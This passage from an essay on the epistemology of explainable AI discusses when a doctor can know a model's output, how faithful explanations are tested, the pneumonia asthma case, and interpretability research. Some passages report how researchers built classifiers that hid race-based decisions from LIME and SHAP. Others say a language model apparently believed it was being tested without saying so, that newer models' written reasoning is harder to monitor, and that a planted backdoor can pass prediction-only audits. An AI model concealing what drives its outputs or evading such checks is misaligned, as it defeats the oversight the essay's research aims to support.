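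The exact wording of the condition also matters. Suppose a doctor believes a lump is benign because her hospital's network correctly classified it as benign, but a tenth of the equally accurate copies that the developer might have supplied would have classified it as malignant. Vandenburgh's definition covers only cases in which the doctor holds the same belief, so her belief could still be safe. Pritchard's covers whatever belief about the lump she would have formed in the same way. If "the same way" means believing whichever copy the hospital received, she could easily have believed something false.

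Williamson doubts that a general rule can settle such questions. In his view, whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. He warns that anyone who applied safety without relying on judgements about knowledge would probably get the wrong answer. A hospital can use the safety condition to decide which cases to investigate, but not as a simple pass-or-fail test.

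### Using explanations to find unsafe cases

Vandenburgh does not think people should trust a model just because its explanation looks sensible. The explanation may not describe the model adequately, and users may not know which features are the right ones. He proposes using explanations to search for nearby cases the model would get wrong.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "gull" and an explanation marks the water behind the bird. A researcher can replace the gull with a warbler and keep the water. If the classifier still labels the photograph "gull", it may have been right about the original for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues obtained this kind of evidence about the Covid-19 detectors by editing X-rays.

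The researcher does not have to believe the explanation, because the evidence is the classifier's output on the edited photograph. If the explanation is wrong, the edit may have no effect. The search may then also miss the feature that matters, so failing to find an unsafe case is only weak evidence that there are none.

A case that fools the model shows that its belief is unsafe only if the case could easily have occurred. Patients' shoulders are often a few centimetres higher or lower, but warblers may hardly ever appear in front of open water. Vandenburgh treats the edited bird photograph as a nearby case. He acknowledges that animals and their backgrounds are not independent, but suggests it may be reasonable to treat them separately because people can change one without the other. This fits poorly with his discussion of SARS, where a possibility stops being nearby if it is rare enough.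 The fourth premise is therefore too strong as it stands, because relying on the wrong feature makes a belief unsafe only if that feature could easily have been present without the right answer.

Vandenburgh himself gives an example in which an irrelevant feature does no harm. A model must say whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

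and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The model is always right, although y affects its calculation.

The attribution method SHAP, with x = y = 0 as the reference case, would give x a 1.15 share of z and y a 0.15 share when both are 1. A reader might conclude that the model partly relies on an irrelevant feature. But SHAP would give y no share of the final answer, because changing y never changes that answer. An explanation that gives an irrelevant feature a share is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the model's answer could easily have been wrong.

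An explanation can also introduce a new source of luck. Suppose a doctor believes a correct diagnosis because a map marks the patient's lungs, when the network responded to the patient's shoulders. She has a reason for her belief, but the reason is false. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) similarly compares AI systems that act correctly but give incorrect explanations to Gettier's cases. A convincing explanation might make the doctor more confident without bringing her closer to knowledge.

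### A doctor who cannot check the prediction

Vandenburgh's objection applies to models that use the wrong features or work in the wrong setting. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that opacity can prevent knowledge even when a doctor has evidence that a system is reliable. In the paper's example, an opaque AI system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return, and a doctor forms a belief based on that prediction.

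They deny that the doctor's belief is knowledge because the system is opaque, AI systems sometimes malfunction, he cannot check whether the output is correct, and the stakes are high. They say that if his belief is true, he is lucky, and that luck is incompatible with knowledge. That last claim is common in philosophy, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes versions of it from Russell in 1912 to much more recent writers.

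Schmidt and colleagues support their argument with a modified safety condition, Safety\*, which the doctor's belief meets only if it could not easily be false relative to his perspective. Suppose the system works perfectly and uses all the right medical features. On Vandenburgh's account, the doctor may well be in a position to know that its prediction is correct, but on Schmidt and colleagues' account he is not, because from his perspective the prediction could easily be wrong.

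It is hard to see why this follows if the doctor has good evidence about malfunctions. Suppose he knows that engineers have audited the system and found one faulty output in 100,000. A malfunction is then improbable from his perspective too. Schmidt and colleagues can still say that his belief could easily be false, but only if "easily" depends on more than how probable he should think an error is. It might also depend on the stakes, if even a remote possibility of error matters when a mistake could kill a patient. But then the doctor could know that a prediction is correct when he enters it in a research database, and no longer know this when he uses the same prediction to choose the patient's treatment. Some philosophers accept this consequence, while others think the stakes affect what he should do but not what he knows.

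The argument may also rule out too much ordinary medical knowledge. Doctors rely on blood tests from machines that occasionally malfunction, and few could explain how the machines work. But a doctor can often repeat a blood test or compare it with the patient's symptoms. A prediction that cancer will return within ten years is much harder to check, and rerunning the network would seldom help. Another difference is that somebody understands the blood analyser, which is in line with Koskinen's point about instruments. That difference matters only if the doctor's knowledge can depend on someone else's understanding, and an account based on the doctor's own perspective would have to explain how it can.

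The four grounds suggest some remedies. A hospital could use a separate program to detect malfunctions, or ask a specialist to assess the patient without seeing the prediction. Either would give the doctor a check on the system without explaining how it works. *Critical Engagement* recommends more transparency, so that doctors can assess a model's reasons as they would a colleague's and revise their own judgements, and argues that they can gain knowledge this way. Transparency would be the most direct remedy for the doctor's inability to check the output, provided that the reasons are really the model's and that he can tell good ones from bad.

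### Whether harmless wrong features matter

A reliabilist can accept that a model uses an irrelevant feature and ask what harm it does. According to Vandenburgh, Mishra (2021) replies this way in *Transparent AI*, holding that a bad result from an explanation matters only if it leads to unreliable performance in practice. But Mishra also argues that Durán and Jongsma, who defend computational reliabilism, underestimate how much some forms of transparency can contribute.

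In most practical cases, the two sides would recommend the same thing. If a detector relies on the position of patients' shoulders, a reliabilist should also want to know, because another hospital may position patients differently. The two sides disagree only when the wrong feature reliably predicts the right answer. Suppose a classifier is used in a place where gulls always appear over water, warblers never do, and neither fact is likely to change. A reliabilist has no reason to object if the classifier relies on the water. Vandenburgh would say it gets the right answer for the wrong reason, but his own safety condition may not support this objection, since a warbler could not easily have appeared over water.

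He also has a moral reason to object. People can reasonably complain when an algorithm uses the wrong features to make a decision about them. A patient might feel wronged if a hospital refused her a test because of where her shoulders were in an X-ray, even if the refusal was medically correct. But her complaint is about how the hospital treated her, and it could be justified even if the doctor knew she was healthy.

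### Whether acting requires knowledge

The claim that people need knowledge before they act is harder to defend in medicine than in court. Suppose a well-calibrated model estimates a patient's risk of a blood clot at 3 per cent, and doctors scan everyone above 2 per cent. The doctor does not know that the patient has a clot, and she would probably be wrong to believe it. She should still order the scan, because waiting for knowledge is also a decision and might be more dangerous.

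A defender of the knowledge requirement could say that the doctor acts instead on her knowledge that the risk is about 3 per cent. The question of safety then applies to that estimate, and it is unclear whether she knows the risk if an equally accurate model would have put the same patient at 1 per cent. But she can be reasonably confident that the risk is high enough to justify a scan without being certain of the figure. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* develops a reliabilist account of when people's credences about an AI system's trustworthiness are justified.

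The bus example is probably persuasive partly because the court is assigning blame. The Blue Bus company can fairly demand evidence about what it did. A doctor who offers a scan does not accuse the patient of anything, and the main question is whether the expected benefit exceeds the harm. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* describes a legal standard that also does not require knowledge. A doctor's liability depends on whether the care was reasonable in the circumstances, and in principle a doctor could be liable for failing to use an accurate AI device that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis.

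Clinical trials can also justify acting on a model's predictions without knowing that each one is correct. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) reports an argument by Babic and colleagues that high-stakes medicine should rely on well-designed trials of safety and effectiveness, not on explanations of black boxes. A trial can show that patients do better when doctors follow a model's advice, even if nobody knows which pieces of advice were right. Such a result is a strong reason to use the model for similar patients, but it does not support Vandenburgh's kind of trust, in which a doctor accepts each output as true without further inquiry.

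### Whether knowledge requires safety

Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. Guindon (2025) argues for this view in *Luck and normative achievements*, drawing on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by people's intellectual abilities. Someone who thought that ability was enough could say that the driver knows he is looking at a real barn, because he recognises it with good eyesight. Pritchard rejects that verdict in such cases, according to *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*. If Guindon is right, showing that a doctor's belief is unsafe does not show that the doctor lacks knowledge.

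Schwarz, in *Epistemic luck*, objects that safety has the wrong structure, because any true belief is safe if the fact it concerns could not easily have been different. For example, a program that calls every odd number prime is right about 7,919. That number is prime in every possible world, so a person who believes the program's answer holds a safe belief, even though the program's method is terrible. Pritchard can exclude this case by also counting false beliefs that person would form in the same way about other questions, such as whether 7,917 is prime (it is divisible by 3). But safety then depends again on how well a method performs on similar cases, much as Buijsman's version of reliability does.

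### Facts and standards

Some of these disagreements are factual. A hospital can edit X-rays to test whether its detector responds to shoulder position, and it can measure how often that position varies among its own patients. It can also count SARS cases and record malfunctions. The results could settle whether a particular belief is likely to be wrong, and everyone in the dispute has reason to want them.

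Other disagreements would remain even if the hospital had all this information. Suppose a network uses the right features, has done well in a trial on similar patients, and malfunctions once in 100,000 cases, but no doctor can check its individual predictions. Vandenburgh could accept that its users know what it tells them, while Schmidt and colleagues would deny this when the stakes are high. A reliabilist might say that the doctors' beliefs are justified and that treatment doesn't depend on whether they are also knowledge. More data about the network would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what a doctor needs before she may believe a prediction or act on it.

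## Faithfulness: whether an explanation describes the model

An explanation is evidence about a model only if it describes the model correctly. Faithfulness is the degree to which it does so. Judging faithfulness takes testing, because a reader can see at a glance only how plausible an explanation is, meaning how right it looks to them.

### Looking right and being right

Suppose a Covid-19 detector responds to the letter in the corner of an X-ray. A faithful map of what influenced its prediction would mark that letter, though a doctor who assumed the detector worked properly might conclude that the mapping software was broken. A map that marked the lungs instead would be plausible but unfaithful.

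Comparing a map with an expert's outline of the diseased area therefore does not test faithfulness. Rawal, Fu and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) that people often consider an explanation good because it marks the correct part of an image, whether or not the model used that part.

A faithful explanation can also mislead people about the world. In Lipton's pneumonia example, a faithful explanation would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, although asthma does not protect patients. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this gap between explaining the model and explaining the world would remain even if the model were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Neither property shows that the model reaches an outcome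 the way the world does. A scientist who wants to know what causes a disease still needs theory or experiments, though a faithful explanation may suggest what to look for.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) notes that the most faithful explanation of a network would be a complete description of it, which nobody could take in. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and an engineer looking for a fault needs more detail than a doctor deciding whether to trust one prediction. But an explanation can mislead by what it omits, as the attribution for the readmission network did by leaving out how heart failure and past admissions combine.

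### How to test an explanation

Researchers seldom have a correct explanation to compare with a new one, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They have four main kinds of test:

- They randomise the model's parameters. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model learned.
- They remove the features that the explanation calls important. The prediction should change more than it does when they remove other features.
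- They plant a known dependence, for example by training a model on images in which only one object determines the label. A faithful explanation should point to that object.
- They intervene on parts inside the network. If an explanation claims that a part has a certain effect, changing the part's activity should produce that effect.

Removing features is easy, but the results are hard to interpret. Blacking out part of an X-ray creates an image unlike any the network has seen, and the prediction may change simply because the image is strange. Rawal and colleagues add that LIME, SHAP and many other methods also work by artificially varying the inputs. A removal test makes the same assumption as these methods, so it may give them better scores without showing that their explanations are right.

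### Maps that ignored the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, popularised randomisation as a test. They took a widely used network that classifies photographs and replaced its learned parameters with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back towards the image. After each step they made new saliency maps and compared them with the originals. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

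The methods Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers had destroyed. The maps did change for GradCAM and for the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output.

Another method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, often black, to the real image. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several steps of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values had no relation to the original almost as soon as randomisation began. The outline survived because the method multiplies the accumulated gradient at each pixel by that pixel's difference from the reference. With a black reference, a black pixel gets zero whatever the network has learned, so a white digit on a black background produces a map shaped like the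 digit.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each digit as evidence for the answer.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. An edge map of a bird would look the same for every network, so it cannot explain why a particular network answered "bird", even though it may seem to.

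*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. It reports tests on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation marked the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly between trained and random networks. The paper concludes that the result of a randomisation test depends on the task. If a photograph has only one prominent object, the maps may all show that object's outline even if they depend on the network.

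Failing a randomisation test is therefore good reason to distrust a method on similar images, though the method may still be reliable elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence in a method's favour. For example, a program that converted a network's parameters into a pattern of dots would explain nothing, yet it would pass easily because new parameters would produce a different pattern.

### Explanations that concealed discrimination

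Adebayo and colleagues studied networks that nobody had designed to deceive, but in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) asked whether a dishonest developer could hide what a model does. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, they built a classifier that decided real cases entirely by race or sex. One predicted that every African American defendant was likely to reoffend and that nobody else was.

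The researchers report that they were able to hide what these classifiers relied on. In their tests, standard versions of LIME and SHAP never identified race or sex as important, although nothing else affected the decisions.

This shows that a regulator cannot clear a company's model on the strength of these explanations alone. The researchers had to design their classifiers to hide discrimination from the explanations, so the result is not evidence that explanations of ordinary models usually conceal it. In this case, simply comparing the decisions about African American defendants with those about everyone else would have revealed the discrimination immediately.

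### What an attribution cannot reveal

An attribution can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the model. A patient who reads that a blood-test result added 20 points to her risk may infer that lowering the result would lower the risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferences like this are sometimes no better than guesses.

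Consider two invented models that use only the blood test. The patient's level is 10, and the reference case has a level of 0.

- Model A starts at a risk of 10 per cent and adds 2 points for every unit, so it gives the patient 30 per cent.
- Model B also starts at 10 per cent. It adds 3 points per unit up to a level of 8, where the risk is 34 per cent, and then subtracts 2 points per unit, so it also gives the patient 30 per cent.

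SHAP attributes 20 points to the blood test in both models, because that is the difference between the patient's risk and the reference risk. But if her level fell to 9, her risk would fall to 28 per cent under model A and rise to 32 per cent under model B, and the attribution does not show which model is in use.

The theorem generalises this example to attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model's prediction is the sum of its features' separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect.

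The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around the patient's value and that some reference cases lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with simple adjustments elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

Suppose a user has to decide from an attribution whether a model's output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let sensitivity be her chance of answering "falls" when it falls, and specificity her chance of answering "rises" when it rises, each for the model on which she does worst. Under the theorem's assumptions,

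sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result. The same limit applies to judging whether the model responds to small changes in a feature at all. A feature with an attribution of zero may still affect the output.

This result concerns the worst case, and the networks people train in practice might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, examined 20 test cases per network, and compared what the attributions implied with what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image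 result is weaker evidence about how people use saliency maps, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature and people usually look at whole regions.

The theorems leave several things possible. If a model is linear, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. A user can also skip the attribution and query the model directly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than some rate L, and the user wants to know whether varying one feature within a range δ can change it by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries can detect such a dependence with probability

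1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and without false alarms. If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries give a 92 per cent chance. The cost rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, the researchers estimate that a chance of over 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries, which a computer can often run quickly. For thousands of pixels this approach would be hopeless.

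The 20 points correctly describe how the patient's risk differs from the reference risk, and the theorems do not show that SHAP miscalculates its attributions. The mistake is to treat the points as a prediction of what would happen if her blood changed. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise people to define the question before choosing a method.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single features can also fail for much simpler functions that have only one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of features. For the readmission network, this could mean giving 40 points to the admissions and heart failure together rather than dividing an effect they produce jointly.

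### When explanations disagree

Rawal and colleagues used four methods to explain a neural network's single prediction that a patient had diabetes. The patient's body mass index counted as evidence against diabetes under SHAP but as evidence for it under Integrated Gradients. Both explanations might be correct by their own definitions, since the methods use different calculations and reference cases, but a doctor who saw only one would not know about the other.

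Schuster and Boge propose two requirements for explanations that people can trust. First, each method should give similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for clearly different ones. The maps that stayed similar after randomisation violated this requirement. Second, methods with the same purpose should agree about a given prediction, but not when they are explaining different things. They reason that if methods prone to different errors reach the same result, the result is less likely to be an error of any one method.

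They acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and they leave the question of how closely the two are related to future experiments. Popular methods may not be independent enough for this kind of check. LIME and SHAP both query a model on artificial cases and fit a linear model to the outputs. In Slack and colleagues' experiments, neither method flagged race or sex, so they agreed and were both wrong. Agreement between two similar methods is therefore little evidence that either is correct, although disagreement is still a useful warning.

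Rawal and colleagues want to measure the quality of explanations so that people can choose between them. They object to scoring an explanation of a linear model by whether it puts the features in the same order as the model's weights. An explanation that ranked the first of two features higher would get full marks whether the weights were 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although those models are very different. Their own measure, AXE, tests how well the features that an explanation ranks as most important predict the model's output by themselves, using real cases from the dataset. They report that it detects the kind of deception Slack and colleagues demonstrated.

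AXE avoids the problem of artificial cases, but a feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. In the example of the pharmacy's blue lids, lid colour would predict the output of a model that used only the antibiotics record, and would do so as well as the record itself. An explanation that named the lid would therefore score as highly as one that named the drug. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing one feature without the other, which would create an artificial case.

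*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) suggests withholding explanations for cases where the model had too little training data, because they may be irrelevant. This would spare doctors a detailed explanation of little more than a guess. But a faithful explanation of a guess could be useful to an engineer, so the hospital might do better to show it with a warning.

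### Looking inside the network

Attributions relate a model's inputs to its output. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what happens in between by identifying parts of a network, working out what each responds to, and showing how they produce the output together. Oh and Jin point out that such an account, however detailed, describes only the network.

More than one explanation of a model may pass the same internal test. Suppose two neurons, which are small calculating units in a network, can each produce a warning without the other. A researcher who disabled them one at a time would see no effect and might conclude that neither mattered. A researcher who disabled only one might conclude that the remaining neuron explained the warning, whichever one it was. Researchers would have to disable both to discover that the warning needs at least one of them, and nobody can test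 every combination of neurons in a large network.

Researchers also disagree about which parts to study. Some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so many researchers concluded that networks pack several concepts into each neuron and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. This second model only approximates the network, so an explanation of its parts might not be faithful to the original. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the second model is mostly unnecessary. He reports that after ordinary improvements in design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of an image network are easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and although these interpretations are plausible, they still need to be tested.

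An explanation can also look right by chance. If a researcher searches 100,000 neurons for one that responds to harmful text, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing to respond in a small sample, about 100 will look right by coincidence. The researcher therefore needs to check the chosen neurons on text that wasn't used in the search.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, measured how well neurons do what their descriptions suggest. They selected neurons in language models by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's usual contribution to a model's internal activity steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The steering results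 are good evidence that the neurons have roughly the effects described, but the detection results suggest that a description can be broadly right and still be a poor guide to individual cases.

Another approach translates a network's activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a pattern of activity and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so the two models could in principle come to use a phrase as a private code that means something else to a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods. One of these findings was that the descriptions indicated that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes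 believed it was being tested when it had not said so.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey describes a change of focus for the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind that work. The team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey considers translating activity into text one of the more promising tools, and Anthropic already uses it for some of its monitoring of deployed models. But the team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

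### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can also write its own explanation. If a doctor asks for a patient's risk of readmission, the model may write several paragraphs of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a figure. The reasoning is easy to read and often plausible, but the model may have reached the figure in some other way.

A tester can check whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a clue. Suppose she adds a note that a senior doctor expects the risk to be low, and the model's risk estimate falls from 40 to 15 per cent. If the written reasoning includes only the patient's age and past admissions, it has left out what changed the answer. She can also alter a step in the reasoning and have the model continue from there. If the estimate never changes, it probably did not depend on that step.

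Lindsey worries that written reasoning will become a less useful guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that problems are harder to catch by reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than by reading that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, those steps must help produce the answer. A reader has less reason to think so when the model can solve the problem without them, though any particular piece of reasoning may still be accurate.

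### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using models that people can read directly, so that the model is its own explanation. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation simpler than the model it describes must be wrong about some cases, because otherwise people could use it in place of the model. She also argues that for tables of meaningful data, such as medical or criminal records, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.

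The linear score for readmissions supports her argument. A nurse who adds up the points is doing the model's own calculation, so she knows how it reached 9. Nobody needs to randomise the weights or compare rival attributions to check the explanation. When a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one, a hospital has good reason to prefer it.

However, correlated features limit what anyone can learn from reading a model. If blue lids are correlated with antibiotics and an infection model gives all its weight to the lids, a reader might wrongly conclude that antibiotics do not matter. A score could also leave out race but use postcodes that largely reveal it. A reader would be right that race is not in the formula, but the score might still treat patients of different races very differently.

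A linear model can also be too large to serve as its own explanation. Suppose a model gives ten features a weight of 0.5 each and 1,000 others a weight of 0.01 each. For a patient with every feature, the ten large weights contribute 5 points and the small ones contribute 10. A doctor who read only the ten largest weights would miss two-thirds of the score. The full list would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could keep it in mind, so the hospital would have to summarise it. The summary would be a post hoc explanation, and someone would have to check that it was faithful.

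## The argument from a good explanation to a credible model

Suppose an explanation of a pneumonia model has passed every test of faithfulness, and it shows the model relying on age, blood pressure and other things that doctors check. Many people would take this as a good reason to use the model. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. It shows the model relying on what experts recognise as relevant.
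3. A model that does so will keep predicting well in its intended use.
4. The model is therefore credible for that use.

Wang and colleagues don't need the third step because they define credibility partly as agreement with experts, but a hospital does need it because it wants to know whether the predictions will prove accurate. Even if the explanation is faithful, the hospital has to ask whether the explanation could have missed something the model relies on, and whether relying on the right things is enough.

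### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one set of records, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

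The reason came from another model, which was less accurate but consisted of rules that people could read. One rule was the pattern in Lipton's pneumonia example, that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent them home.

A held-out test could not have exposed this danger, because the patients in the test had received the same care. Records from another hospital would not have helped either if its doctors also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The rule alarmed only people who knew something about asthma and how the hospital would use the prediction.

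Nobody had looked inside the neural networks, but the researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, because they were trained on the same data. The researchers knew how to fix this, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have rated them as low risk too. The project chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

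Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors returned to the problem with a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It has a curve for each feature, showing how risk changes with that feature, and a few two-way charts for pairs of features. The prediction depends on the sum of these terms. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read.

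The new model also associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease and reports that the rules from the 1990s had not included chest pain or heart disease. If the project had fixed the asthma problem in a neural network and then used the network because the remaining rules looked sensible, a pattern that nobody had seen might have put patients with heart disease at risk.

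Caruana does not think the asthma pattern is simply an error. Asthma patients did survive more often under the usual care, so an insurer predicting how many patients will survive should use the pattern, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. Experts therefore need to know what a model is for before they can judge whether it relies on a feature appropriately.

He recommends keeping such features in the data and correcting the trained model. If a hospital deleted the asthma field, the model might learn part of the same pattern from a related field, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to notice. But doctors have to choose the corrected value from medical knowledge, because the records contain little evidence about asthma patients who did not receive intensive care. A corrected model would probably score slightly worse on the old records, since the asthma patients in them really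 were less likely to die.

The case is strong evidence that inspecting a model can reveal a dangerous fault that testing would miss, but much weaker evidence that a model is safe when people inspect it and find nothing wrong.

### Scrutiny as a precondition

In *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities*, Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues (2021) argue that a model must be open to scrutiny to be credible. They write about models that predict people's choices, such as whether to travel by bus or car, which governments use to decide on policies. If a readable model has a positive weight on cost, so that people seem to prefer a service when it becomes more expensive, the researcher knows that something is wrong and where to look. The researcher can't find the cause of an equally strange prediction from an opaque model by reading its parameters.

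They borrow an example about hotels, which raise their prices in the busy season. Because prices and occupancy rise together, a travel agency could use published prices to estimate how full hotels are. But if a government used the same model to assess a tax on hotel rooms, the model would predict that higher prices would fill more rooms. As with asthma, the correlation is useful for predicting what happens under existing practice but misleading for someone who plans to change that practice.

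Aboutaleb and colleagues go further and say that understanding a model's parameters gives it a "certificate of credibility". They say its predictions may be imprecise but will at least go in the right direction. But a prediction can go in the right direction and still be too inaccurate to plan with. Suppose a fare rise of one euro would lose a bus company 400 passengers a day. In the company's records, fares rose while the city was growing, so a model fitted to them predicts a loss of only 100. The weight on cost has the right sign, but if the company raises the fare, it will lose four times as many passengers as it planned for.

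Modellers in this field also often revise a model several times before its weights look sensible. Weights with the expected signs are some evidence for the model if they appear at the first attempt, but much weaker evidence if they appear at the fifth, because the modeller would have kept revising until they did.

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) gives a more general argument for scrutiny. Infinitely many models fit any set of observations but predict different values for the next one, so every estimate of a model's errors depends on assumptions that the data cannot establish. Nobody can list in advance all the ways future cases will differ from the test cases. Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before discovering that the laws do not always hold. Scorzato concludes that even impressive predictions never justify trust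 in a model on their own.

This applies to physics as much as to neural networks, so Scorzato needs a reason to treat them differently, and his reason is the number of assumptions. A good scientific theory covers a wide range of phenomena with few assumptions, and scientists can usually say in measurable terms where it applies. With a neural network, nobody knows which details of the training affect the predictions, so he counts the initial parameters and the training data among its assumptions. People cannot review billions of assumptions, and he thinks this makes it hard for them even to say what they are assessing. He calls interpretability a precondition for any plausible assessment of reliability.

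He is right that a test score needs assumptions, and the experiments on underspecification support his worry about the details of training. But his conclusion is too strong for a narrow use. A hospital that tests a network on a random sample of its own patients has to assume that next month's patients will be similar, but it need not assume anything about the network's parameters. If a network with a billion parameters and a model with three have the same accuracy on the sample, the usual margin of error is the same for both. The network's complexity becomes a problem when the hospital asks which changes would make the test out of date.

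Like Duede, Scorzato makes an exception to his argument for suggestions that people check by other means. He also doesn't reject networks just for being complex, since there is often no simpler model that does the same job.

### Failures that predictions cannot reveal

Suppose a hospital's records have a box for patients transferred from a clinic that will open next month. The box is blank for every patient so far. Model A ignores the box. Model B is the same as model A, except that it subtracts 30 points from a patient's risk if the box is ticked. The two models make identical predictions for every past patient, so they have the same accuracy, AUC and calibration. When the clinic opens, model B will underestimate the risk of patients transferred from it.

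Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, consider every measure that testers could calculate from the inputs, correct answers and predictions in the data they use to approve a model. They prove that, for any gap in accuracy of less than 50 percentage points, there are two models that match on all these measures but differ by at least that much in use. No test based only on such data can tell the two apart better than chance. In their demonstration, the two models made the same predictions in testing, but one was 82 per cent accurate in use and the other 41 per cent.

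The proof relies on a dormant feature, which is zero in all the approval data and becomes active later. A second theorem covers features that vary slightly during testing, for which the measures are nearly the same instead of identical. Shakhovska and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such models can exist, and do not claim that models in use typically have a fault like this. Such a fault could occur by accident, or an attacker could create it by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's output.

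They conclude that detecting these faults before a model is used requires access to its internal structure, such as its weights. Buyers who cannot inspect a model would then need an audit by the seller or a third party. However, a tester could also find the fault in model B by ticking the box on an old record and rerunning the model. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only predictions for unaltered cases from the approval data.

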